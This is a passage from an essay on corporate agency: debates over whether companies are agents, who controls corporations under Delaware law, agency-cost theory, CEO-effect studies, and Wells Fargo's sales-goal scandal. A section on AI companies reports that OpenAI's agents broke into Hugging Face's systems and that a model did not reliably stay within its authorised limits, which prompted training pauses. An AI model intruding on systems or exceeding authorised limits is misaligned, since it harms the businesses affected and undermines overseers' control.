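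However, this works only if Brown and Clark have the same kind of preference. Suppose Brown wants to keep the plant open, while Clark mainly wants the company to accept that its other plants can cope. If the board votes on the premises, Brown votes no on both, the cattle premise fails and the plant stays open. If the board votes on the closure itself, Clark joins Adams in supporting it, since a rejection might lead the company to deny that the other plants can cope. The plant then closes, so the same preferences produce opposite results under the two procedures.

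A reductionist can accept this correction, because the members' procedure is also a fact about how they deal with one another. The way Moen identifies preferences is a more serious problem. If a tactical vote reveals one preference and an honest vote reveals another, every possible vote fits the theory. To test it, we would need separate evidence of what Brown cares about, such as emails or earlier votes. Brown may also have voted honestly out of duty, or without thinking about tactics.

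Moen's argument is weakest when different people settle different premises. He discusses a group in which one half decides whether P is true and the other half decides whether P implies Q. The group then accepts Q although every member rejects it. Moen calls this "a very special case", but large companies commonly divide questions this way. For example, cattle buyers might provide a forecast and the operations department an estimate of spare capacity. An outsider who knows their findings and the company's policy on closures can predict whether a plant will close. One could also explain the decision by describing what each employee did and why. Both explanations work, so Moen cannot prefer the one about individuals on the grounds that the other fails.

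### Are group agents useful fictions?

In his 2023 paper, Moen concludes that group agents are fictions, although often useful ones, because an explanation that does without them assumes less. Saying "The company wanted to cut costs" is quicker than explaining who wanted what. Talk of the company's will may also give a decision more authority than a list of directors would. Researchers can also model a group as if it had a mind. Specialists in international relations, for example, may treat a country as wanting to cut its defence budget if it believes that a rival will do the same, without thinking that countries literally want or believe anything.

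The claim that group agents are fictions goes further than the claim that they are redundant. We can fully explain a traffic jam by describing the drivers, and the jam is still real. Someone who holds the "redundant" form of realism that Townsend discusses sees group agents similarly. Moen's principle of parsimony, which he takes from Daniel Dennett, is specifically about minds: we should attribute no more intelligence, rationality or consciousness to a system than we need to understand its behaviour. This has some force against the idea of a corporate mind with an inner life, but less against List and Pettit, for whom a company's belief is only a state that plays a certain role in what the company does.

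Pettit rejects the idea that group agents are fictions. As Moen presents his argument, a company's agency is real if we can reliably interpret its behaviour by attributing beliefs and desires to it. List is more cautious and treats the success of such interpretations as good evidence of agency, but not as proof.

List and Pettit also compare a group's members to neurons. We do not call a woman's belief that it will rain a fiction just because her neurons produced it. Moen answers that neurons, unlike directors, have no aims and do not try to anticipate one another. Pettit accepts that people differ from cells in this way. In *Five elements of group agency* he contrasts human groups with beehives, whose members do their part more or less mechanically. A company operates only because its members intentionally go along with it, even if some took the job to avoid starving.

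Both sides therefore accept that directors differ from neurons, but this doesn't settle the dispute. The difference shows that we can explain a board's decision by treating the directors as agents, but we might still learn more by treating the company as an agent too. To rule that out, Moen needs his claim that individuals control what the company decides. But some individual or other can control a decision that would have been the same whoever had been in charge.

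### Acting through a spokesperson

Kirk Ludwig offers reductionists a way to treat sentences such as "the company filed for bankruptcy" as strictly true even if companies are not agents. *Proxy Agency* (Ludwig 2017) describes cases in which what one person or group does counts, under the right conditions, as something another person or group has done. For example, we say that a corporation has filed for bankruptcy when its lawyers file the papers, and that the United States has entered into a treaty when the US Senate ratifies it.

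The conditions concern a person's role. A spokesperson can make an announcement for a company because the relevant people accept that whoever holds this post speaks for it. If a forklift driver reads out the same words without authority, the company has announced nothing. Ludwig calls the post of spokesperson a status role. A banknote similarly works as money because people accept it as such, but a person in a status role fulfils the role's function by acting intentionally.

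This helps reductionists explain how a company can decide to close a plant that all three of its directors want to keep. The chair announces the closure, and the announcement counts as the company's because the members accept the voting procedure and the chair's authority to announce its result. All of this could be true even if the company had no beliefs.

Pettit, by contrast, thinks that what the spokesperson declares becomes the company's own attitude. A follower of Ludwig could agree with Pettit about everything people said at a press conference and did afterwards, and still deny that the company had acquired an attitude.

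Ludwig's account explains why the lawyers' act counts as the corporation's, but not why they filed. To explain that, we need either particular people's reasons or something like a company policy. The acceptance the account requires must also be quite minimal. Many of Tyson's 133,000 employees probably could not name the people who sign its official filings. They accept these people's roles only in the sense that they go along with rules they may never have read, and much of the signers' authority comes from the law.

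In *Proxy Responsibility* (2026), Garcia-Godinez applies an account based on Ludwig's to states and corporations. His examples of acting through a proxy include a landlord who sells property through an estate agent and a jury that delivers its verdict through a foreperson. The landlord can decide to sell before hiring anyone, so it is clear whose decision the estate agent carries out. The foreperson delivers a verdict that twelve jurors reached together. A reductionist must likewise identify the people for whom a corporation's lawyers act, and it is less obvious whether these are the directors, the shareholders or everyone who works there.

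### Which facts make the difference?

Reductionists can also raise a causal objection. If the directors' votes are enough to close a plant, the company's own judgement seems to contribute nothing to the closure. Philosophers know this problem mainly from debates about the mind. If events in the brain are enough to move an arm, it is unclear what the decision to move it could add.

List and Menzies (2008), in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, reply that the objection relies on a principle that holds in some cases and fails in others. In their account, a cause makes a difference to its effect, meaning that the effect occurs if the cause is present and would not have occurred without it. We can then ask whether the higher-level fact or the lower-level facts that realise it meet both conditions.

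Suppose that twelve of a company's fifteen directors vote to close a plant. Without a majority, the plant would have stayed open, but it would still have closed if one director had voted differently. The existence of a majority therefore made a difference to the outcome, while the exact pattern of votes did not. Fifteen directors can produce a majority for closure in 16,384 different ways, and any of them would have had the same effect. List and Menzies argue that in such cases the higher-level fact is the cause and the particular facts that realise it are not.

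Now suppose that seven directors firmly support the closure, seven firmly oppose it, and Brown casts the deciding vote to keep the plant because Brown grew up in the town. The outcome again depended on a majority, but it also depended on Brown's vote. If we said the company kept the plant because it cares about the town, we would expect it to spare the plant at the next review too, even if Brown had retired by then. An explanation that names Brown gives us a better idea of what to expect.

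List and Spiekermann (2013) apply this reasoning to social science in *Methodological Individualism and Holism in Political Science*. They accept that social phenomena result from what individuals think and do, but hold that we need group-level explanations for patterns that would survive changes in the individuals who produce them.

Lawrence Shapiro agrees with List and Menzies that the original objection depends on a tendentious idea of causation. But in *Mental Manipulations and the Problem of Causal Exclusion*, he thinks they put too much weight on whether a higher-level cause is sensitive to how lower-level facts realise it. In a company, this sensitivity can also depend on which changes we consider. A decision to close a plant might stand if any one director were replaced, but not if the controlling shareholder sold their stake.

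Reductionists can also reply that "At least eight directors voted for the closure" is a statement about directors, even though it doesn't name them. The first case therefore counts against explanations that list every vote, but it doesn't show that the company is an agent. To show that, a realist needs a case in which an attitude of the company made the difference.

Suppose a company cuts capacity because its plans assume that cattle will stay scarce. The assumption could have come from a board vote, a consultant's report or a plan written by people who have since left. The company would have made the same cuts in each case, because its managers treat the assumption as settled when they make decisions. An assumption that guides decisions in this way is close to what a functionalist means by a belief. A reductionist can still say that enough people with enough authority relied on the assumption.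 But that description no longer depends on any particular person's opinion about cattle, and the managers need not even believe the assumption themselves.

When directors vote tactically, the result depends on what they want, and the company's official findings may be a poor guide to it. However, Moen's explanation does not depend on who the directors are, since anyone who wanted to save the plant as much as Brown did would have the same reason to vote no. If the company gives whoever holds Brown's post a bonus for keeping that plant open, its pay scheme explains more of the vote than Brown's character does.

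### What remains in dispute

Moen agrees with List and Pettit that a group consists only of its members and the way they are organised, so he can accept that a company's judgements supervene on facts about them. They disagree about explanation, as individualists and holists in the social sciences did long before them. Van Bouwel's history of that dispute identifies lively periods around 1900, in the 1950s, and in the 1980s and 1990s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodological Holism in the Social Sciences* distinguishes two claims that holists make. One is that social scientists cannot do without explanations in terms of groups, and the other is that such explanations do not always need an account of how individuals produced the result.

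Someone can accept that group explanations are indispensable and still want to know what the individuals did. Pettit's position allows for this, since he argued with Frank Jackson that explanations at different levels give complementary information about the same event. Moen says he does not reject this view, but he objects that the group-level explanation often gives too little information. He and Pettit are therefore closer on explanation than on whether group agents exist.

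Moen and a redundant realist could agree on every explanation of a company's behaviour and still disagree about whether it is an agent. Moen requires an agent to be indispensable to the explanation, whereas a redundant realist would count the company as an agent if it met the conditions for agency, even if its behaviour could always be explained, at greater length, in terms of its members.

Whether reductionism succeeds also depends on what counts as a fact about members. If only their beliefs and desires count, it is false, because a board's decision also depends on its procedure. Reductionism is much harder to refute if it can also include roles, procedures and agreements, as economists do when they describe the firm as a nexus of contracts. But this broader version rules out less, since a realist can accept that a company is its members organised in a certain way and still hold that the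 beliefs belong to the organised group.

Other disagreements depend on evidence. *Open Empirical and Methodological Issues in the Individualism-Holism Debate* argues that the central problems now include empirical questions about when social scientists can explain things at the group level and how much they need to know about individuals. For a company, the main empirical question is still how much of its behaviour would continue if different people held its jobs.

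## Do owners or executives steer the corporation?

Anyone who calls a corporation a tool should be able to say whose tool it is. The obvious candidates are its shareholders, its directors and its chief executive. They often want different things, so a defender of the tool view has to show that the company follows one of them when they disagree.

### What the law lets each of them do

Tyson Foods is incorporated in Delaware, the leading American state for incorporating public companies. The Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* gives directors authority over the business unless the charter provides otherwise. Shareholders have no right to run the business from day to day, according to a textbook on Open Casebook, so they cannot order the board to close a plant or keep one open.

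Holders of a majority of the voting shares can normally remove any or all of the directors without giving a reason. The main exception is a staggered board, where only some seats come up for election each year. Shareholders can remove a director from such a board early only for cause, such as misconduct, unless the charter allows removal without cause. The Tyson partnership could probably replace a board that refused to close a plant, but it could not close the plant by voting its shares.

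Courts rarely interfere with a board's decisions. The State of Delaware's official guide, *The Delaware Way*, describes the business judgement rule as the centrepiece of the state's corporate law. Under this rule, a court presumes that directors acted carefully and in good faith, and leaves their decision alone even if it turned out badly. Directors can lose this protection if most of them had a conflicting interest, and they may not break the law to make money. Carelessness counts against them only if it amounts to gross negligence, and even then the company's charter can spare them from paying damages. According to the law firm Skadden's note on a recent case, *Delaware Court Reaffirms Deference to Directors* (2026), shareholders who accuse directors of bad faith in overseeing a company still face a "daunting high hurdle".

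The same rule protects a board that dismisses its chief executive. In the Delaware Court of Chancery's *DSM Holdco, Inc. v. Demoulas*, a 2026 ruling about a family supermarket business, the judge found that the directors had acted in good faith when they suspended and later dismissed the chief executive during a dispute among the family shareholders. Shareholders can tell the board what they want even when they cannot give it orders. Akin Gump's *Delaware Court of Chancery Upholds CEO Termination Under the Business Judgment Rule* concludes that directors may consult shareholders and consider their quarrels, as long as the directors sincerely believe they are serving the company.

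Courts are more suspicious when a controlling shareholder does business with the company, for example by selling it land at a high price. But the Delaware statute now protects most such deals from challenge if disinterested directors on a committee or disinterested shareholders approve them, or if the terms are fair. Controlling shareholders and other insiders also have some say over which state's law applies. When TripAdvisor decided to reincorporate in Nevada, shareholders complained that the move would protect insiders from future lawsuits. The Delaware Supreme Court held that protection from lawsuits nobody had yet brought or threatened did not call for a strict review of fairness (Holland & Knight, 2025).

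### Must directors maximise profit?

A legal duty to maximise profit would limit how far directors could use a company for their own ends. American lawyers have argued for a century about whether such a duty exists, usually starting with the case of Henry Ford. Ford, the majority shareholder in his motor company, stopped paying special dividends so that he could reinvest the money. The Dodge brothers, who were minority shareholders, sued, and Ford testified that he wanted to spread the benefits of industry to his workers. In 1919 the Michigan Supreme Court said that a business corporation exists primarily for the profit of its stockholders and ordered the company to pay a dividend, though it let Ford go ahead with his expansion plans.

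The law professor Lynn Stout dismissed the court's statement about profit as an offhand remark. In *The Dumbest Business Idea Ever* (Stout, 2013), she also rejects the view of ownership behind it. In her account, shareholders own shares, which are contracts with the company, and the company owns itself. Its board may decide to keep the profits and spend them on wages, research or charity. She also argues that directors are not legally the shareholders' agents, because a principal has the right to control an agent and shareholders have no right to control directors. Since the business judgement rule protects any director who isn't enriching himself, Stout concludes that managers have no enforceable duty to maximise profit.

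Stephen Bainbridge, another law professor, replied in *Why We Should Keep Teaching Dodge v. Ford Motor Co* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022). He argues that the remark about profit was essential to the result, because the Michigan judges could order a dividend only after finding that Ford had abused his discretion by putting others ahead of the shareholders. He adds that Delaware's courts have arguably gone further, because their version of the rule omits the word "primarily". Bainbridge also relies on Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, who accused scholars on Stout's side of pretending that directors need not make stockholder welfare their sole end.

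A later dispute over the classified-advertising website craigslist supports Bainbridge on what the law requires. Craig Newmark and James Buckmaster controlled the company, and the only other shareholder was eBay, which owned 28.4 per cent. After eBay launched a competing site, the two men adopted several measures against it, including a "poison pill", a device that makes it ruinous for an outsider to build a larger stake. They defended the pill as a way to preserve the site's community-minded culture. Chancellor William Chandler of the Delaware Court of Chancery struck it down in *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Newmark* (2010). He wrote that directors who choose a for-profit form must promote the company's value for its stockholders: "The 'Inc.' after the company name has to mean at least that." *The Corporate Objective after eBay v. Newmark* (2017) opens with this passage.

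But Chandler let Newmark and Buckmaster keep their staggered board, which took away eBay's power to elect a director by itself. Potter Anderson's *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Newmark* gives his reason: the directors had a rational business purpose in keeping confidential information from a competitor. In defending the company against eBay, the two men lost only where they could not give a commercial reason.

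Some judges have even supplied the commercial reason for a decision themselves. Philip Wrigley, who controlled the Chicago Cubs baseball team, refused to install lights for night games, saying he was thinking of the neighbourhood. *Will the Real Shareholder Primacy Please Stand Up?*, a review of Bainbridge's book in the *Harvard Law Review*, reports that an Illinois court did not take him at his word, suggested ways his policy might increase profits, and dismissed the case.

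The review explains such results by distinguishing what directors ought to do (the standard of conduct) from what a court will check (the standard of review). The reviewer accepts Bainbridge's conclusion that the directors of a solvent Delaware company have a formal duty to maximise shareholders' wealth. But judges cannot reliably tell a failed plan to make money from one that never aimed at profit, so they seldom try. Bainbridge himself, in *The Profit Motive*, defends "wide and substantially unfettered discretion" over how directors pursue shareholder value. Lipshaw (2021) goes further and calls the shareholder-wealth maxim meaningless, arguing that the business judgement rule permits almost any use of a surplus that someone can connect to the good of the enterprise.

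Bainbridge and Stout would therefore predict the same outcome in most lawsuits. They disagree about whether a duty that courts hardly ever enforce is still a duty. Such a duty may matter to directors who believe in it, and it restricts the reasons they can give in public. But a director who wants to keep a plant open for the sake of the town can often do so by saying that a loyal workforce is good for business. So the law alone does not make the company a tool of its shareholders.

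Stout also argues that shareholders have different goals, which bears directly on the instrument view. Some plan to sell within weeks and others are saving for retirement. For several years, she writes, BP kept its share price high by saving money on safety. Investors who owned only BP shares gained, particularly if they sold before the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, while investors with broad holdings also owned shares in other businesses that the spill damaged. Some shareholders therefore wanted less spending on safety and others wanted more, and a company cannot be the instrument of both.

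### The price of a perk

Economists usually approach the question of control through the theory of principals and agents. Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, start from the point that if the principal and the agent both pursue their own interests, the agent will sometimes do what the principal would not have chosen. The principal can spend money on monitoring, including audits, budget limits and pay schemes. The agent can spend money on bonding, meaning guarantees of good behaviour. Whatever the principal still loses is the residual loss. Agency costs are the sum of monitoring spending, bonding spending and the residual loss.

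Jensen and Meckling start with a manager who owns a whole company and then sells part of it. If the manager keeps 95 per cent of the shares, spending a dollar of the company's money on personal comfort costs the manager only 95 cents. Now suppose the manager sells a larger part, and five perks would each cost the company $100,000. The manager values some more than others, and buys each one that is worth more to the manager than the manager's share of its cost.

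| Perk | Worth to the manager | Manager owns 100% (bears $100,000) | Manager owns 50% (bears $50,000) | Manager owns 5% (bears $5,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grander office | $120,000 | buys | buys | buys |
| Gift to a favourite charity | $90,000 | declines | buys | buys |
| Supplies from a friend's firm | $60,000 | declines | buys | buys |
| Oversized computer | $30,000 | declines | declines | buys |
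| Thicker carpets | $10,000 | declines | declines | buys |

Suppose the company would be worth $10 million without any perks. A sole owner buys only the office, which leaves the company worth $9.9 million. If the owner sells half the shares and stays on as manager, buyers who expect nothing to change will pay $4.95 million. The manager will then buy two more perks, the company's value will fall to $9.7 million, and the buyers will have overpaid by $100,000.

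Buyers who foresee this will pay only $4.85 million. The manager then has $4.85 million in cash and shares worth the same amount, a total of $200,000 less than the company was worth before the sale. Jensen and Meckling prove that whenever buyers correctly predict how the manager will behave, the manager bears the whole fall in the company's value. In the example, the two extra perks are worth $150,000 to the manager, who therefore ends up $50,000 worse off. The manager would gain by spending anything up to that amount on an auditor who could guarantee no extra perks. This is why managers may agree to supervision that nobody has forced on them.

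In the model, outside shareholders have no votes and one manager makes all the decisions, so it is not evidence of who controls a company, though it does show how someone in control may behave. Jensen and Meckling suspected that a bigger problem than perks was that a manager whose stake shrinks has less incentive to do the work of finding profitable new ventures.

In *The Invention of Corporate Governance*, Ma and Shleifer (2025) question whether large companies waste as much as the theory predicts. They imagine a chief executive who owns 5 per cent of a company worth $1 billion and has no other wealth. A worthless investment of $100 million would cost the executive $5 million, a tenth of their wealth. Few people would pay that for the glory of running a bigger company. Owning shares deters self-dealing much less, because an executive who diverts a dollar of the company's money into a private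 account gains a dollar and loses five cents.

Jensen and Meckling also defined the firm in a way that fits poorly with the idea of a tool. They wrote that most organisations are legal fictions that serve as a nexus, or meeting point, for contracts among individuals, including employees, lenders, suppliers and customers. In their view, the firm's behaviour results from a balance among these parties' conflicting aims. They compared this behaviour to that of a market and pointed out that nobody mistakes the wheat market for a person with intentions. Gindis (2020), in *On the Origins, Meaning and Influence of Jensen and Meckling's Definition*, reads this definition partly as a response to the American politics of the early 1970s.

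Comparing the corporation to a market rules out a corporate mind, but it also makes it harder to say who uses the corporation, since no one uses the wheat market to set the price of wheat. Readers who concluded from the same article that managers are the shareholders' agents were instead assuming that the company has a rightful user and the problem is that someone else controls it.

Milton Friedman thought executives should make money for shareholders because they were the shareholders' employees. Hussain (2012) points out in *Corporations, Profit Maximization and the Personal Sphere* that Jensen's later case for maximising value gave shareholders no special standing. Jensen argued that society wastes least when every firm maximises its value, so a company ought to do this even if its own shareholders would prefer something else.

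In Chicago Booth's *Forget Maximizing Profit. Let's Be Merely Profitable*, John Paul Rollert argues that people who run their own businesses care about money, but also about friends, leisure and their reputation in the town. Large bonuses and grants of shares push an executive to set those other concerns aside. If the scheme works, the executive acts differently from how an ordinary owner or manager would if left alone. A company could then pursue profit more single-mindedly than anyone in it, because its people respond to the way it pays them. Someone who sees the corporation as a tool would reply that somebody designed the pay scheme, and would look for that person on the board.

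### Scattered owners and dominant founders

Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means documented in 1932 that the top managers of large American companies often owned only a tiny fraction of the shares. The rest belonged to many people, none of whom had much reason to study the accounts or organise a vote. Berle and Means concluded that managers had control without ownership, and feared that they would use that control to enrich themselves.

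Dean Baker argues in *Businesses and DEI* that top managers run companies in their own interest and treat decent returns to shareholders as a cost of doing business, as they treat wages. He writes that directors whom the board nominates for re-election win well over 99 per cent of the time, so a director who wants to keep a well-paid seat has little reason to annoy colleagues by asking whether the chief executive is paid too much. In 2023 the head of General Motors earned $29 million and the head of Toyota $6.7 million. The pay figures give his view some support, but pay differs between countries for many reasons, and near-certain re-election might also mean that boards nominate people whom shareholders like.

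Shareholders are also less scattered than they were. According to *Will the Real Shareholder Primacy Please Stand Up?*, individuals held about two thirds of American shares in 1979, whereas institutions such as mutual funds now hold over 70 per cent. Activist investors can buy a small stake and win these institutions' support for a change of management. Takeovers also threaten executives. Ma and Shleifer report that 143 of the 500 largest American companies lost their independence during the 1980s. A chief executive with no controlling shareholder therefore has a lot of freedom, but can lose it quickly when the share price falls.

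Companies with a dominant owner are different, and they are common outside the United States. Ma and Shleifer write that economists who studied other countries in the 1990s found that most large companies there had a controlling shareholder, often with a larger share of the votes than of the profits. In many of these countries, the main danger was that the controller would move assets or profits out of the company at everyone else's expense. The Belgian billionaire Albert Frère described the position of minority shareholders as "small minority shareholder, small fool; big minority shareholder, big fool".

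A founder with most of the votes is the best case for the instrument view, because the founder can dismiss the directors and can't be dismissed by anyone. Newmark and Buckmaster ran craigslist for years without trying to maximize profit, which a board answerable to scattered investors would have had trouble doing. But a court reversed some of their actions, as another court had done to Ford. A controlling founder has wide discretion over the business but much less over how to treat the other shareholders.

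### How much does the chief executive matter?

If chief executives steer companies, a company should change when it gets a new chief executive. This is hard to test fairly because boards choose new leaders for a reason. A board that wants to cut costs will hire a cost-cutter, and the cuts that follow might have happened under anyone the board would have accepted.

In *Managing with Style* (2003), Marianne Bertrand and Antoinette Schoar followed some 500 top executives who had each worked for at least two large American companies. After accounting for each company's usual behaviour, the year and changes in the company's circumstances, they tested whether the remaining differences followed managers from one company to the next. For example, if a company borrowed unusually heavily while a certain executive was there, they checked whether the next company to hire that person did too. They found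 such personal styles in investment, borrowing, takeovers and cost-cutting. Their model explained about five percentage points more of the variation in return on assets when it included the managers.

Some differences in company policy follow managers from one company to another, but this may be because boards hire people for their known style. *Managers with and without Style* (Fee, Hadlock and Pierce, 2013) therefore separates departures the company did not choose, such as deaths and illnesses, from those it did. Company policies changed no more than usual after the unchosen departures, but changed more after the chosen ones. This suggests that a new leader and a new policy often arrive together because the board wanted both.

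*Do CEOs Matter?* (Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon, 2020) uses records from nearly 13,000 Danish companies, most of them small or medium-sized, to compare a company's performance when its chief executive was in hospital with its performance under the same chief executive at other times. When a chief executive spent ten days or more in hospital, the company's operating return on assets fell by a little over one percentage point. The absence of other senior executives had no similar effect. The fall was larger when the chief executive was young or when a family controlled the company.

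Of these designs, the Danish one gives the best reason to think that chief executives affect profits. But it measures what a company loses when the post is temporarily empty, and that loss can occur whatever direction the executive had been taking the company. The instrument view also needs evidence that companies go in different directions under different people. Fee, Hadlock and Pierce looked for this in companies that had lost their leaders by chance, and did not find it.

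Researchers in a third group of studies estimate how much different factors contribute to the variation in profit across companies and years. In 1972, Stanley Lieberson and James O'Connor studied 167 large companies over twenty years and attributed roughly 15 per cent of the variation in profit margins to changes of leader. Some later researchers reported a considerably larger share.

Markus Fitza objected in 2014 that chance alone would produce much of this effect. If a company's profits vary at random for sixteen years under four chief executives who make no difference, some executives will have better luck than others, so their average results will differ. With *k* leaders over *N* years, the leaders will on average appear to explain (*k* − 1)/(*N* − 1) of this random variation, which here is 3/15, or 20 per cent. Shorter terms make the apparent effect larger, because luck has less time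 to even out. Fitza estimated that the part of the effect that could not be luck was about 5 per cent or less. Quigley and Graffin replied in 2017 that his method understated the effect, and that better statistical models still find one well above chance.

Neither estimate settles how much chief executives steer, because two leaders with equally good results might have closed different plants, and a variance study of profits would not show the difference. Together, the studies suggest that chief executives usually matter somewhat, more in small and family companies, and that boards, industries and inherited circumstances account for much of what people credit to them.

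### AI companies and the pressure to keep up

AI companies have recently provided unusually public evidence about who controls a firm. In November 2023 the directors of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, had more freedom than almost any corporate board. They governed a non-profit organisation that controlled the business, and investors in the business could not vote them out. On 17 November they dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them.

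After OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, Microsoft, the company's largest investor, offered him a job, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to follow him unless the directors resigned. Within five days Altman was chief executive again, and three of the four directors who had removed him had left the board. A law firm that later reviewed the episode for OpenAI concluded that the old board had acted within its discretion. The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but they could not keep him out without risking the loss of most employees.

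Altman had no votes with which to force his return to OpenAI. He depended on employees and an investor who had their own reasons for wanting him back, including the value of their stakes, so the episode is limited evidence that the company was his instrument. It better supports the more modest claim that legal authority over a company gives little control if the people who do its work will not go along with it, and that a popular chief executive may have more practical control than a board that nobody can remove.

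Executives at these companies often say they have less control than outsiders imagine, because any company that slows down alone will fall behind. In February 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, rewrote its safety policy and removed its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. In July, employees of AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, followed it with an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and seeking cooperation between governments.

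The reasoning resembles a standard problem in game theory. Suppose every company would prefer that all of them slow down, but each would do worst by slowing down alone. Then all of them will keep going, including those whose leaders wish they could stop. Replacing a chief executive would not help, since the successor would face the same choice. If this describes the industry accurately, no one is using its companies as tools to set the pace. The argument is also convenient for executives, because it shifts responsibility for their decisions to rival companies.

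The same companies' decisions in the summer of 2026 show that competition left them some choice. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI suspended part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. According to its own account, *Path to Astra* (2026), it also kept its largest planned training run of that kind on hold until 28 August. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had stopped external tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some riskier training for several weeks. In September, after further incidents, OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. The Associated Press reported that it would resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October public release of a new model, GPT-6.1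 Astra, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

These decisions slowed the companies in a race that they describe as close, even though no rival had agreed beforehand to stop too. They are evidence against the claim that competition dictates everything an AI company does. They are weaker evidence that a leader could halt development for a year for reasons of conscience. The longest of the completed pauses lasted weeks, and a company whose software has just attacked another business has commercial and legal reasons to stop and repair it. Almost any management might have done the same, just as almost any meatpacker might close a plant when cattle are scarce.

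Amodei committed Anthropic to accepting outside evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and in response to his essay Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. One executive's decision changed what another was willing to do, which would not happen if they were merely reacting to a market they could not influence. A few days later, Mark Zuckerberg suggested that the industry did not need to slow down, although Meta had delayed a model of its own over safety and security concerns. He faces much the same competition as Amodei and Altman, and no shareholder or director can remove him because he holds a majority of the votes at Meta. His different answer is therefore some evidence that the person in charge matters.

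Anthropic's revised policy makes the claim that competition leaves a company's leaders no choice easier to check than most such claims. It implies that a company with a large lead is free to pause and that one without a lead is not. If a company that was well ahead met the conditions for a pause and carried on anyway, its leaders could no longer make that claim.

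## How are members who deviate from the corporation's mandate brought into line?

Whoever steers a corporation, its plans depend on people who had no part in making them. Some will think a plan is wrong, and others would rather do less work or take home more money. Both deviate if they depart from the operative mandate, which is the conduct the corporation rewards in practice.

Suppose Davis works at a bank branch and comes to believe that one of the bank's products harms most of the customers who buy it. Selling it is legal, and the bank expects Davis to sell it. The sales can continue even if nobody changes Davis's mind. There are several other ways to deal with the objection, and most don't require anyone to give Davis an order.

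### Hiring, self-selection and promotion

A corporation doesn't have to change the minds of objectors who never join or don't stay. Someone who strongly disapproves of sales targets may never apply, and a candidate who says in the interview that she would discourage customers from buying the product probably won't get the job. Many who are hired and dislike the work soon leave. The psychologist Benjamin Schneider described this cycle of attraction, selection and attrition in *The People Make the Place* (1987), and argued that it makes the members of an organisation more and more alike.

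Employers can select for conduct they would be embarrassed to ask for. *Self-Interest through Delegation* (Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, 2010) reports three laboratory experiments in which principals repeatedly had money they could share with a recipient. Some principals decided how much to share, while others hired agents to decide for them. Recipients got significantly less when agents decided, and in many cases close to nothing. A principal who would have felt mean keeping everything could hire an agent to make that choice, and the agent could think of it as doing the job. Similarly, a branch manager who would never tell staff to mislead customers can hire people with outstanding sales records without asking how they achieved them.

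If Davis stays, promotion is the next way the corporation selects for conformity. The sociologist Robert Jackall interviewed managers at large American companies for *Moral Mazes* (1988). A former vice-president told him that what is right in a corporation is "what the guy above you wants from you". Managers who believe this have a reason to keep their doubts to themselves, and those who voice doubts tend not to be promoted.

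Even a mild bias has a large effect when it repeats. If a fifth of the bank's recruits share Davis's view and are half as likely as their colleagues to win each promotion, then after four promotions they make up only about one in 65 of the remaining managers. The bank has dismissed nobody, but almost none of the people who decide which objections to take seriously ever shared Davis's.

### Pay, quotas and monitoring

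Pay makes it expensive to act on an objection. If the bank pays Davis $300 a month in commission on the product, Davis loses that money by refusing to sell it, and colleagues with milder doubts will sell it rather than give up the commission.

A quota enforced by the threat of dismissal works differently from commission. On commission, Davis can sell a little less and earn a little less. With a quota of twenty sales a month, nineteen may be no better than none, so anyone who has made nineteen by the last afternoon has a strong reason to find one more by any available means.

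Monitoring prevents members from deviating quietly. Without it, Davis might have kept the job for years while selling the product only to customers who insisted on it. Once a manager sees each employee's sales every day, Davis must either sell more or explain why not, which would reveal a private scruple and make the disobedience open.

But when an employer can measure only some parts of a job, strong rewards for those parts draw effort away from the rest, as the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991. A bank can count the accounts its staff open more easily than it can find out whether customers wanted them. Quotas and monitoring may therefore stop staff from refusing to sell but encourage them to deviate in another way, by faking sales.

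### Wells Fargo's sales goals

This happened on a large scale at Wells Fargo, one of the biggest US banks. For years its executives told investors about its success in cross-selling, or selling more products to existing customers. They aimed for eight products per household, and branch staff had corresponding goals.

In September 2016 the bank agreed to pay $185 million to federal regulators and the city of Los Angeles. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, one of the regulators, said in its order that employees had opened about 1.5 million deposit accounts and applied for about 565,000 credit cards that customers may not have authorised. Some employees moved customers' money into the new accounts to make them look genuine, or invented email addresses to enrol customers in online banking. After a wider review, the bank raised its estimate to 3.5 million potentially unauthorised accounts.

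The bank's formal policies prohibited opening accounts without the customer's consent, its staff had ethics training, and there was a hotline for reporting misconduct. But its sales goals encouraged employees to break the rule on consent. The bank's independent directors wrote in their April 2017 investigation report that managers called some sales plans "50/50 plans" because they expected only half of the regions to meet them. In 2020, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal bank regulator, alleged in charges against former executives that managers checked employees' sales daily or even hourly, and that the bank threatened to dismiss people who missed their goals and dismissed some of them.

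Wells Fargo also dismissed about 5,300 employees for sales misconduct between 2011 and 2016, or roughly 1 per cent of the retail bank's staff each year. An employee could therefore lose her job for missing her sales goal, even if she followed the rules, or for breaking the rules to meet it.

The operative mandate depended on how likely employees were to be punished for missing the goal and for cheating. A shortfall showed up immediately in the daily figures, but the regulator alleged that for a time the bank's checks for false accounts flagged only the most extreme 0.01 to 0.05 per cent of employees for investigation. If that is right, the operative mandate was close to "meet the goal, and don't stand out among those who cheat". This could have been the rule even if no executive wanted it or wrote it down.

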